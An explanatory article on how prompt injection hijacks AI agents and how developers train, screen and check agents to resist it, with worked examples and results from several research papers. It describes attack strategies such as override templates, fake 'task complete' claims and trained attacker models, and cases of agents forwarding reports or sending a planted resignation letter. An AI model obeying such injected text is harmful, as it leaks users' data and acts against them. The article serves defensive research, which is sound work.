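# Adversarial training, classifiers and analyst models for recognising malicious instructions to AI agents

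## What makes an instruction malicious, and why agents confuse it with a legitimate one

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can open web pages, search a mailbox, run code or send messages, and it chooses these steps itself to reach a goal set by a person. Most of this work involves reading material written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to make a language model follow their instructions. It is *indirect* when it arrives in material that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, document or e-mail. David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

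Developers have three main ways to make an agent recognise and resist such text. They can train the agent on attacks (adversarial training), screen incoming text with a separate classifier that labels it clean or injected, or add an analyst model that reasons about whether an instruction or proposed action serves the user's request. All three assume some view of which instructions an agent should follow.

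### The agent loop

A finance manager might ask her e-mail agent which supplier invoices are due this week. The agent starts with her request and a system prompt, in which the developer describes the agent's job and lists its tools. The model uses both to generate a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. In this case, the call is a search of the inbox. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result, called the tool output, to the conversation. The model then runs again on the whole conversation and may make another tool call, for example to open one of the messages it found. The loop ends when the model produces an answer that contains no tool call.

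He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injection, give this a compact form. At step *t* the model acts on the context

*H*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's task, the *a*'s are the agent's earlier actions and the *o*'s are the tool outputs. The developer and the user control *s* and *u*. The outputs come from outside, and anyone who can send the manager an e-mail can write part of one. Since each context contains all the outputs before it, a single contaminated output stays in front of the model for every later step.

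Suppose a supplier's e-mail gives the amount and due date of an invoice, and below these an attacker has added a line telling the agent to forward the quarterly report to "the auditor", at an address the attacker controls. That line is the injected instruction. The rest of the e-mail is harmless, and the agent needs it.

### Why the model receives everything as one text

Software splits all of this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model as one sequence. Role tags mark where each message begins and where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The application sets the role, so an attacker cannot simply relabel his own text. But the tag is just more input to the model, which has to learn in training how much weight to give it.

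Older systems have had the same problem. The telephone network once carried commands to the switch on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle could pass for a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how phone companies fixed this in the 1980s with a signalling system that moved commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models offer nothing comparable, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

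The older measurements support his view, within their limits. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests of nine language models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Rewording the prompt, optimising it and fine-tuning the model all failed to produce reliable separation while keeping the model useful. Part of the reason is that a conventional model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token comes from. The word "forward" therefore enters in the same form from the manager's request and from the supplier's e-mail. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architectural change that rotates the embeddings of data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens. Developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the original training. The lack of a boundary is therefore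 a result of how developers currently build models, and it is less clear whether David C is right that it is inherent in the technology.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how current models interpret role tags. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role the model has assigned to each token. The researchers trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of the five role tags, so that the probes would not learn writing style instead. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88%, and the tool role never more than 20%, so the models treated text that sounded like a user as user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

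This misreading correlates with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a private file, using the same command each time and varying only the text that framed it. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the command scored lowest on the probes' measure of user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest. A framing that raises the probe's score could also make the command more persuasive in some other way. The researchers partly addressed this by controlling for the role that each framing claimed, and the relation held. A larger limitation is that the four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

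If the finding holds more widely, it changes David C's picture somewhat. Models evidently do represent internally who is speaking, but that representation follows the style of the text more closely than its tag, and an attacker controls only the style. A model might then resist the line in the supplier's e-mail either because it identifies the line as coming from a tool or because the line resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues think present models rely mostly on this resemblance, which would leave them exposed to any attack with an unfamiliar form.

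### Authority as the test of legitimacy

"Forward the report to the auditor" is an ordinary request when the manager types it, but an attack when it appears in the supplier's e-mail. The wording alone cannot distinguish the two, because the difference is who has authority over the task. An instruction is legitimate when it comes from a person with that authority, or from a source to which such a person has delegated it. It is malicious when an attacker without that authority writes it to make the agent serve the attacker's purposes. Many instructions in an inbox are neither. A supplier who writes "please reply by Friday" means no harm but has no authority over the agent, so the agent should treat the request as a fact about the e-mail, which the manager may want to know.

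The large developers have written this test into their rules. OpenAI's specification ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override, system instructions, developer instructions, user instructions and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text come last and have "no authority" unless a higher-ranked source grants them some. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models separates *principals* (the company itself, the businesses that deploy the model, and users) from *conversational inputs* such as search results and documents. Claude is meant to treat instructions inside a conversational input, such as an e-mail that a user shares, as information. Both documents describe intended behaviour and are not evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification.

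Where a sentence appears is also an imperfect guide to its authority. A user may paste an article into her message without noticing a line at the bottom that asks the agent to search her mail for identity numbers. The line is then part of her message although she didn't write it, and OpenAI wants the agent to ask her before acting on it. Conversely, text from outside the user's message can carry authority. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, which reaches the agent as tool output, and some requests make no sense unless the agent obeys text that a third party wrote. Position therefore gives an agent or detector good but inconclusive evidence of an instruction's legitimacy, and much better evidence than wording alone.

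### Injection and jailbreaking

People often discuss prompt injection together with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a post on training models to rank instructions, OpenAI traces both to the model following the wrong instruction. That diagnosis seems right, but the two problems need different remedies. Refusal is a complete defence against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, but under indirect injection the user is the victim and still needs the task done. If the finance manager's agent stops when it reads the attacker's line, the report stays where it is, but she still does not know which invoices are due. The due date she wants is in the same e-mail as the attack, so the agent has to ignore one part of the e-mail and use the rest.

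*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this combined requirement task integrity, meaning that the agent completes the user's task, rejects the attacker's, and behaves normally when there is no attack. David C describes the weakness itself with an older term from security engineering, the *confused deputy*, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. In the e-mail example, the sender cannot read the manager's files, but the manager's agent can both read them and send mail.

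Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also covers "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious text. That case is structured like a jailbreak, because the user is the adversary.

### Four outcomes and three rates

The agent may or may not produce the manager's list of invoices, and it may or may not forward the report, so her request can end in four ways. Suppose a developer runs the task 100 times, each time with an attack in the inbox, and counts how often each outcome occurs. The figures are invented.

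| | Agent ignores the injected instruction | Agent forwards the report |
|---|---|---|
| Manager gets a correct list | 60 runs | 10 runs |
| Manager gets no correct list | 25 runs | 5 runs |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. The right-hand column gives 10 + 5 runs, or 15%. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. The top row gives 60 + 10 runs, or 70%. Benign utility is the share of runs in which the manager gets her list when the inbox contains no attack, so the developer needs a second set of runs to measure it. If the same agent's benign utility was 85% before the developer added a defence and 80% afterwards, the defence lowered it by five percentage points.

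The ten runs in the top right-hand cell count towards both of the first two rates, so those rates alone are not enough to work out how often the agent behaved entirely correctly. With rates of 15% and 70%, the share of fully correct runs could be anywhere between 55% and 70%. One rate on its own is also misleading, because an agent that stops work at the first sign of anything odd can reach an attack success rate of zero while its utility under attack is close to zero as well.

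The top right-hand cell is the most dangerous for the user, because the answer on her screen looks fine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around this kind of outcome. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no trace of it in its final reply. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent e-mails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent would then also have failed at the user's task, but only someone who knows what is in the inbox would notice. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of these succeeded, about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

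These percentages may overstate how often a typical real attempt would succeed, because the participants could see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. But the rate is per attempt, and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts still clearly raise the chance of success.

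An attack success rate means little without knowing what kind of attack produced it. In a static attack, the attacker writes the text in advance and does not change it in response to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the defended agent responds, revises the text and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. *PIPETTE* notes that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In machine learning it has often meant an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers mean one who keeps revising. The definition here follows the security researchers, though an attacker may both know the defence and keep revising.

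### What the attacker wants, and where a developer can stop him

The forwarded report is an example of data theft, in which an attacker gets an agent to send private information to someone not entitled to it. Frontier Model Forum lists the three conditions that make this possible, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": the agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The manager's agent meets all three. Model theft is obtaining a model itself. A thief can copy the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, or ask the model many questions and train an imitation on its answers. Injection could help with copying if an agent has access to the files, but training an imitation requires no hidden text because the thief only needs to be able to ask the model questions.

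A developer can intervene at three places in the loop, the first being the agent's own weights. Adversarial training updates these weights using attacks designed to defeat the model, so that it continues with the invoices after reading the line about the auditor.

The second is the incoming text. A screening classifier can label the supplier's e-mail as injected before the agent uses it, but if the system then discards the whole message, the agent loses the due date too, and the run falls in the bottom left-hand cell of the table. The classifier will also flag some share of harmless e-mails, called its false-positive rate, which reduces benign utility.

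The third is the agent's outgoing action. An analyst model can check whether a question about invoices gives any reason to forward a report to an outside address. He and colleagues, in their paper on task alignment, argue for basing the decision on the user's task because it stays the same, while an attacker can reword the injected text without limit. The argument is good when the attacker's action is unrelated to the task, as it is here. It has less force in the competition's e-mail scenario, where the harmful action was marking a message as read, which an agent sorting e-mail might do anyway.

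Developers can also impose fixed limits that don't depend on recognising malicious instructions. An agent with no tool for sending mail cannot forward the report, whatever it reads. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone. David C goes further and recommends that developers assume the model can be confused, then work out what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

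## Collecting attacks to train on

Adversarial training needs attacks that succeed against the current agent. A developer collects them in a sandbox, such as a simulated mailbox, so that no real data can leak. Each entry in the collection contains a user's task (list the invoices due this week), an attacker's task (forward the quarterly report to an outside address), and a text that, when it appeared in a tool output, made the agent carry out the attacker's task. Software can usually check whether an attack succeeded, for instance by looking in the simulated outbox for a message to the attacker's address.

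The attack texts can come from hand-written templates, human red-teamers (people who attack a system for its developer), or a second language model trained to write them. These sources differ in cost and in how many of the agent's weaknesses they expose.

### Templates and people

A template is fixed wording with a slot for the attacker's task. Typical templates tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, or falsely say that the user's task is already finished. A program can easily paste them into thousands of tool outputs, but many newer models already resist them. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, tried six templates on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. No template succeeded more than 2% of the time, while an attacking model they had trained succeeded in 24% of single attempts. A collection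 built from templates would therefore contain very few failures for training to correct. Templates can still be useful as a warm-up. *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, uses some of the weaker ones to teach the agent a reasoning format before the main training starts.

People write better attacks than automated methods do. Chen, Zhang and Tramer (2026) say in *Learning to Inject* that the strongest methods still rely on human red-teamers and hand-crafted prompts, although their own paper tries to automate the work. But people are slow. Participants in the public competition described earlier needed about 31 attempts for each success and averaged 19 successes each. In a single training run against one small model, an automated attacker can collect nearly as many successful attacks as all the participants did together. The small model is much easier to fool than most of the competition's targets,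 so the similar totals don't show that the automated attacker is as skilled as the participants.

### Training a model to attack

Automated red-teaming uses a program, often another language model, to find attacks that work. One approach starts a new search for each task, rewriting a text until it succeeds. In Yin and colleagues' tests, three such searches needed between 44 and 114 tries per task on average. Reinforcement learning instead trains the attacking model itself across many tasks, so it can then write an attack for a new task without a new search.

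Both of the leading tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The attacking model receives an attacker's task and writes a group of candidate texts. The developer puts each into a tool output, runs the agent, and gives a reward *r* of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it does not. Each candidate then gets a score relative to its group:

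*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes texts with positive scores more likely and texts with negative scores less likely. If one candidate in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the successful one scores about +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight fail, as usually happens at the start when the agent is well defended, every score is zero and the attacking model learns nothing from them.

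RL-Hammer avoids this problem by attacking an easy model and the defended one at the same time, so that a trick learned on the easy model may also work on the defended one. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), this method reached attack success rates of 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5, while simple templates reached no more than 3% on either model. PISmith attacks only the defended model. While successes are rare, it rewards the attacking model for varying its wording and gives each success up to five times its normal weight.

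Training an attacker takes a moderate amount of computing. Wen and colleagues ran each experiment on a single server of Nvidia H200 processors with 310 training cases. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses RL-Hammer to test a defence, trained each attacker on five A100 processors. But a developer has to repeat the training for every model, because attacks that work on one model often fail on others. Wen and colleagues' attacker for GPT-4o succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-5 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints matched examples from two attackers trained against different defended models. One wrote long texts that kept restating the requested action, while the other wrote short texts claiming that the agent already had the necessary permissions. A developer should therefore collect attacks against the same model it plans to train on them.

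A single expensive training run can also produce attacks with little variety. Wen and colleagues found that their attacking model often settled on a template of one opening and one closing sentence that worked for any goal. They note that an attacker could then discard the model and reuse the two sentences.

### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a commercial version of this process. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. While it is still reasoning, the attacking model can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can then revise and retest the draft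 several times before producing a final version. An outside attacker would not have the reasoning record, because OpenAI does not disclose it to users.

The successful attacks then become training data. OpenAI prioritises those that still work against the current agent, trains an updated agent to ignore them, and releases it. The December 2025 update, which went to all Atlas users, followed the discovery of a new class of attack. In one example, a planted e-mail told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI also adds techniques it observes in real attacks to the same training loop.

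OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It also says that the attacker can lead the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks caused a single wrong tool call. OpenAI's post does not include the number of attacks collected or the agent's failure rate before and after training.

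According to Yin and colleagues, OpenAI has since merged the two stages in a system called GPT-Red, which trains the attacking model and a population of defending models together. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it while finishing their task, so old attacks stop earning rewards as the defenders improve. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures than the previous model on its hardest test of direct injection.

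### A larger collection and a weaker agent

He et al. tested whether the best attacking tool to choose is the one that succeeds most often, since it supplies the most training data. They ran two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, for 250 training steps each against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 560 practice tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step shopping, coding and daily-life tasks, and each paired a user's task with an attacker's.

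On Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the practice tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and produced 4,282. The two were nearly level on the Llama model, where PISmith compromised 27.32% of the tasks and produced 1,783 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 25.18% and produced 1,671.

He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways: by reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for how its own runs turn out, and by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to copy recorded correct actions. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three attacks that were in neither collection. One was static and imitated the markers that separate speakers in a conversation. The other two were adaptive and could revise a text about 250 times. The table gives each agent's highest attack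 success rate across the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings. It did slightly better in the fourth, supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B.

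The sizes of these differences matter more than the three-to-one count. In the first row, attackers hijacked the agent on 19 of 40 tasks after it was trained on the larger set and on 11 after it was trained on the smaller, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*. The other three gaps, including the exception, are only one or two tasks each, which could easily be chance. Simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that adding successful attacks automatically improves a training set, but much weaker evidence that a larger set does harm.

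### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept collecting the same few attacks. They use "strategy" to mean the way a text displaces the user's instruction, for example by claiming that the user's task is complete or by presenting the attacker's task as an item on the agent's own to-do list. The usual reward is 1 for any successful attack, so a model that has found one working strategy gets the same reward for repeating it as for finding another. An agent trained on thousands of versions of the "task complete" claim may learn to resist that claim but remain vulnerable to the to-do list strategy.

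Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by comparing wording. PISmith's bonus for varied wording shrinks to a small base value once the attacking model succeeds often enough. Wen and colleagues added rewards for dissimilar texts, but their attacking model earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences at the start of the text.

The remedy in *PIPETTE* is to measure variety in strategies and pay the attacking model for it. It works in five steps.

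1. *Extract the strategy.* A language model reads each successful attack and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One attack may produce several explanations if it combines strategies.

2. *Build a dictionary.* Another model converts every explanation into a list of numbers, so that explanations with similar meanings get similar lists. With these lists as the columns of a matrix *X*, the program looks for a dictionary *D* of 32 basic strategies and a table of mixing amounts *Γ* that minimise

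   ½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁

The first term is small when mixtures of the basic strategies reproduce the explanations accurately. The second penalises large or numerous mixing amounts, which makes the dictionary sparse, meaning that each explanation uses only a few basic strategies. A language model then names and describes each basic strategy, and the program merges near-duplicates.

3. *Score each new attack.* The program finds the basic strategies that best reproduce the new attack's explanations and passes their descriptions to a grader, which is also a language model. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the way the attack works. Rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, and averaged over the attack's explanations, this rating is the explainability score, *ES*.

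4. *Reward what the dictionary explains badly.* The coverage reward is

   *r*_cov = *Φ* × (1 − *ES*)

   where *Φ* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Without *Φ*, the attacking model could earn the reward by writing nonsense, which no dictionary explains.

5. *Rebuild the dictionary.* Every 25 training steps, the program adds the strategies of attacks that scored below 0.5 and keeps the earlier ones. A strategy that was new at step 20 therefore earns almost nothing extra at step 60.

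Suppose the attacking model writes three texts to get the quarterly report forwarded. The first rewords the familiar "task complete" claim, and the grader gives it a 5. The second uses an unfamiliar strategy and gets a 2. The third is garbled, fails, and gets a 1. The program standardises the ordinary reward and the coverage reward separately within the group, using the formula for *A* above, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5.

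| Text | Ordinary reward | *ES* | Coverage reward | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded claim | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Unfamiliar strategy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| Garbled text | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | −1.77 |

With the ordinary reward alone, both successes would have scored 0.71. The coverage reward gives the unfamiliar strategy four times the score of the reworded one. (The real method uses groups of six and adds a small reward for correct formatting, which would be equal for all three texts here.)

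### How far the evidence supports the explanation

He and colleagues also used the dictionary to test their suspicion. They built dictionaries from growing portions of each tool's collection and measured how well these explained the static attack they had held back. The score should have kept rising if a tool kept finding strategies like those in the held-back attack. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model, and PISmith's stopped rising or drifted down after the first 50 steps. The score for *PIPETTE*'s attacking model reached about 0.60 and 0.77 respectively.

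Agents trained on *PIPETTE*'s collection also resisted attacks better than those trained on either rival collection, on both models and with both training methods in the table. On Qwen3-4B, the worst attack success rate fell to 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised fine-tuning. On the Llama model, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. These results are better evidence than the explainability scores because they don't depend on the grader, whose ratings nobody has checked against human judgement.

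The comparison still does not isolate coverage as the cause. *PIPETTE*'s collection was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. At each of 250 steps, its attacking model worked on 12 practice tasks, while the other two worked on four, and a wider range of situations might by itself strengthen an agent. He and colleagues acknowledge these differences and do not claim that narrow coverage is the only reason for the gap between the two earlier tools. A fairer test would hold the number of attacks and the mix of tasks constant and vary only the strategies.

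Some of Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the range of tasks does matter, at least for the attacker. When they added coding tasks from AgentDyn to PISmith's office tasks, PISmith's single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52%. A developer can reasonably widen both the tasks and the strategies without knowing which contributes more. Blocking attacks that the search has already found might also push it to find new ones. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a tool that audits an agent's data sources for injections already planted there, temporarily disables each one it exposes so that the search moves on. However, it does not produce training data.

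Unlike OpenAI's loop, *PIPETTE* collects attacks on the original agent in a single round and trains on them, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after training. The paper leaves repeated rounds to future work and points out that a second round might be hard to start, because an attacking model that begins with almost no successes has little to learn from.

### Clean tasks and harmless commands

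Training only on attacks would teach the agent to expect an injection in every e-mail, though most contain none. If every training example containing a command were an attack, the agent could do well in training by stopping whenever it read an imperative. The finance manager would then not get her list of invoices whenever a supplier wrote "please reply by Friday".

The collection therefore needs ordinary tasks with no attack in them, on which the agent succeeds only by finishing the job. These make up 25% of the agent's training tasks in *PIPETTE*. But clean tasks do not guarantee that the agent stays useful. He and colleagues included some in every training mix they compared, and supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks still cut the Llama model's benign utility from 40.21% to 15.46%. They suggest that such training can push an agent towards refusing or abandoning a task whenever clean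 text contains something phrased as a command.

Harmless text that contains commands is therefore especially valuable, since it has a command but no attack. AgentDyn includes benign, helpful instructions in its tasks. A developer of the manager's agent might include suppliers' requests for a reply, which the agent should report and not obey, and a checklist that the manager has asked it to follow. The two could be worded almost identically, so the agent would have to check her request to tell them apart.

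### Keeping test material out of training

The developer also has to set aside material for testing before collecting any attacks. An agent trained on a thousand attempts to send money to the same account might learn to distrust that account number, and a test with the same number would then overstate the agent's robustness. A deployed agent will meet unfamiliar tools, tasks and attacks, so the test should include unfamiliar ones too.

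Splitting a benchmark at random can put the same attacks in both the training and test sets. Wen and colleagues supply such a split with RL-Hammer. It starts from 510 cases, which pair each of 17 user tasks with each of 30 attacker's instructions, and randomly assigns 310 to training, 100 to validation and 100 to testing. Practically every test case therefore combines a user task and an instruction that both occur in training, but not together. An agent trained and tested on that split could score well by memorising the 30 instructions.

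He and colleagues train on AgentDyn and test on AgentDojo and a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench. No user's or attacker's task appears in both training and testing, and they also leave the warm-up templates out of the test. The separation from AgentDojo is incomplete because AgentDyn extends it. The two share general tools for e-mail, calendars, banking and files, and some attacks in both have similar goals, such as transferring money to an attacker's account. The AgentDojo results therefore show how the trained agents handle new tasks with partly familiar tools, which is easier than working with a service they have never used.

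## Training the agent to ignore injected instructions

The developer must now use the collected attacks to change the agent's weights. In the same example as before, the finance manager asks about this week's invoices, and the supplier's e-mail contains the attacker's line. After training, the agent should report the due date without forwarding anything.

Training methods differ mainly in how much feedback each example provides. A developer can give the agent a correct response to copy, pair that response with a wrong one, score each of the agent's own attempts as a whole, or score every token in an attempt.

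### Copying the actions from a clean run

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer first runs the agent on an inbox with no attack in it and records what it does: it searches the inbox, opens the supplier's e-mail and gives the manager the due date. The developer then pastes the attack into the e-mail and trains the agent to take the same actions anyway. He and colleagues write the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, as

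*L*(*θ*) = −E[ Σₜ log *π*_θ(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ) ]

*θ* stands for the agent's weights, *H*′ₜ is the context at step *t*, including the attack, and *π*_θ(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ) is the probability that the agent takes the recorded action *a*ₜ in that context. E is the average over training examples. A step adds 1.61 to the loss if the agent gives the recorded action a probability of 0.2, but 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The formula has no term for forwarding the report, which becomes less likely only because the recorded actions take up more of the probability.

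*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to text tasks without tools. Ordinary software separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens, and repeatedly deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens until no imitations remain. Half of the model's training examples are clean. In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction taken from another example. In the last quarter, a fake answer comes before that extra instruction, so that the original task looks finished. The correct response always answers the original instruction. None of the extra instructions is malicious, so the training set takes almost no work to build.

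After training with this method, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. In the tests, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed word, and the fake-answer attack succeeded 96% of the time on undefended versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Answer quality barely changed. GPT-4 preferred the Llama model's answers to a reference model's in 67.2% of comparisons without the defence and 67.6% with it, while the Mistral model's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

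The trained models were more vulnerable to attacks that search for a working text. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which has a language model rewrite the injection repeatedly, still succeeded 9% of the time on the Llama model and 36% on the Mistral model. A method that uses the model's gradients succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues point out that the instructions in their training set were unrelated to the user's task, while 68% of the injections found by the tree search were closely related to it. They suggest training on injections that fit the task, which the attacking models described in the previous section can produce.

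### Preferring the user's answer to the attacker's

Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model a wrong response. SecAlign (2025) and its successor Meta SecAlign, which share authors with StruQ, add one by means of direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training example contains the contaminated input *p*, a preferred response *y*⁺ that gives the manager her due date, and a rejected response *y*⁻ that forwards the report. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, give the loss as

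*L*(*θ*) = −log *σ*(*β*Δ)

Δ = log [*π*_θ(*y*⁺ | *p*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *p*)] − log [*π*_θ(*y*⁻ | *p*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *p*)]

where *π*₀ is the model before training, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the trained model may move from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the manager's answer and halves that of the attacker's. Δ is then log 4, or 1.39, and with *β* set to 1 for simplicity the loss falls to 0.22. The second term pushes the attacker's answer down directly.

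Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to ignore injected instructions. The success rate of a standard static attack on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 26.7% to 5.5%, and benign utility stayed at 92.8%. However, an attacking model trained against the defended model still succeeded on 94% of a set of text tasks.

They trace part of this weakness to responses that follow both the user's instruction and the injected one. In one of their examples, the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity and the injected instruction asks for an extra sentence about the seasons. The Meta SecAlign model explained biodiversity correctly and then added the sentence. An agent making the same mistake would list the invoices and also forward the report. Such a response fits neither the preferred nor the rejected slot in a DPO pair, because most of it is right but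 it also follows the injection.

### Ranking the sources of text

StruQ divides text into only two kinds, instructions and data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, extended the idea to several levels, with system messages above user messages and tool outputs at the bottom. OpenAI first deployed the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and its current *Model Spec* uses a ranking based on the same principle.

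Later work has changed how models learn the ranking. Two methods from 2025 give the model a signal for each token's level in the ranking. Instructional Segment Embedding adds it to the token's input embedding, while augmented intermediate representations supply it to the model's internal layers. The 2026 training set IH-Challenge is the basis for the reinforcement-learning method that Peng and colleagues compare with their own, in which a language model judges each complete response.

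A model trained to rank some instructions above others can still fail badly. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B on the instruction hierarchy, yet when He and colleagues attacked it on AgentDojo, five static attacks succeeded 47.29% of the time on average. GPT-OSS-20B is a small open model, and OpenAI has since changed how it trains its commercial models against injection, so the result is weak evidence about the current ones.

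### Marking tokens inside the model

Some designs change the embeddings of data tokens. *ASIDE* rotates them, while *DRIP* (Liu, Lin and Dong, 2025) learns the change during training. DRIP replaces a data token's embedding *e* with *e* + (*eW* + *b*), where the model learns the matrix *W* and the vector *b*, and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. It also connects the end of the trusted instruction directly to the model's output. In the simplest version, the model predicts each word from the average of its usual state and the state at the last word of the instruction. Liu and colleagues report 66% lower attack success under adaptive attacks than with earlier defences, and no loss of utility. DRIP did less well in an independent test on agents, in which Yang, Ou and colleagues compared it with their own defence in *CODEL* (2026). On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 36.4% to 15.1% with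 Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 18.9% to 15.1% with Llama-3.1-8B, where benign utility also fell from 72.7% to 54.6%.

### One score for a whole run

Reinforcement learning does away with model answers. The agent attempts the manager's task with the attack in place, and the developer's software checks the result. He and colleagues use the reward

*r* = *Φ*_user × (1 − *Φ*_attacker)

where *Φ*_user is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and *Φ*_attacker is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The reward is therefore 1 only when the manager gets her list and the report stays where it is. On clean tasks it is simply *Φ*_user. Because the agent learns from its own behaviour, it gets feedback on mistakes that a recorded run would never contain.

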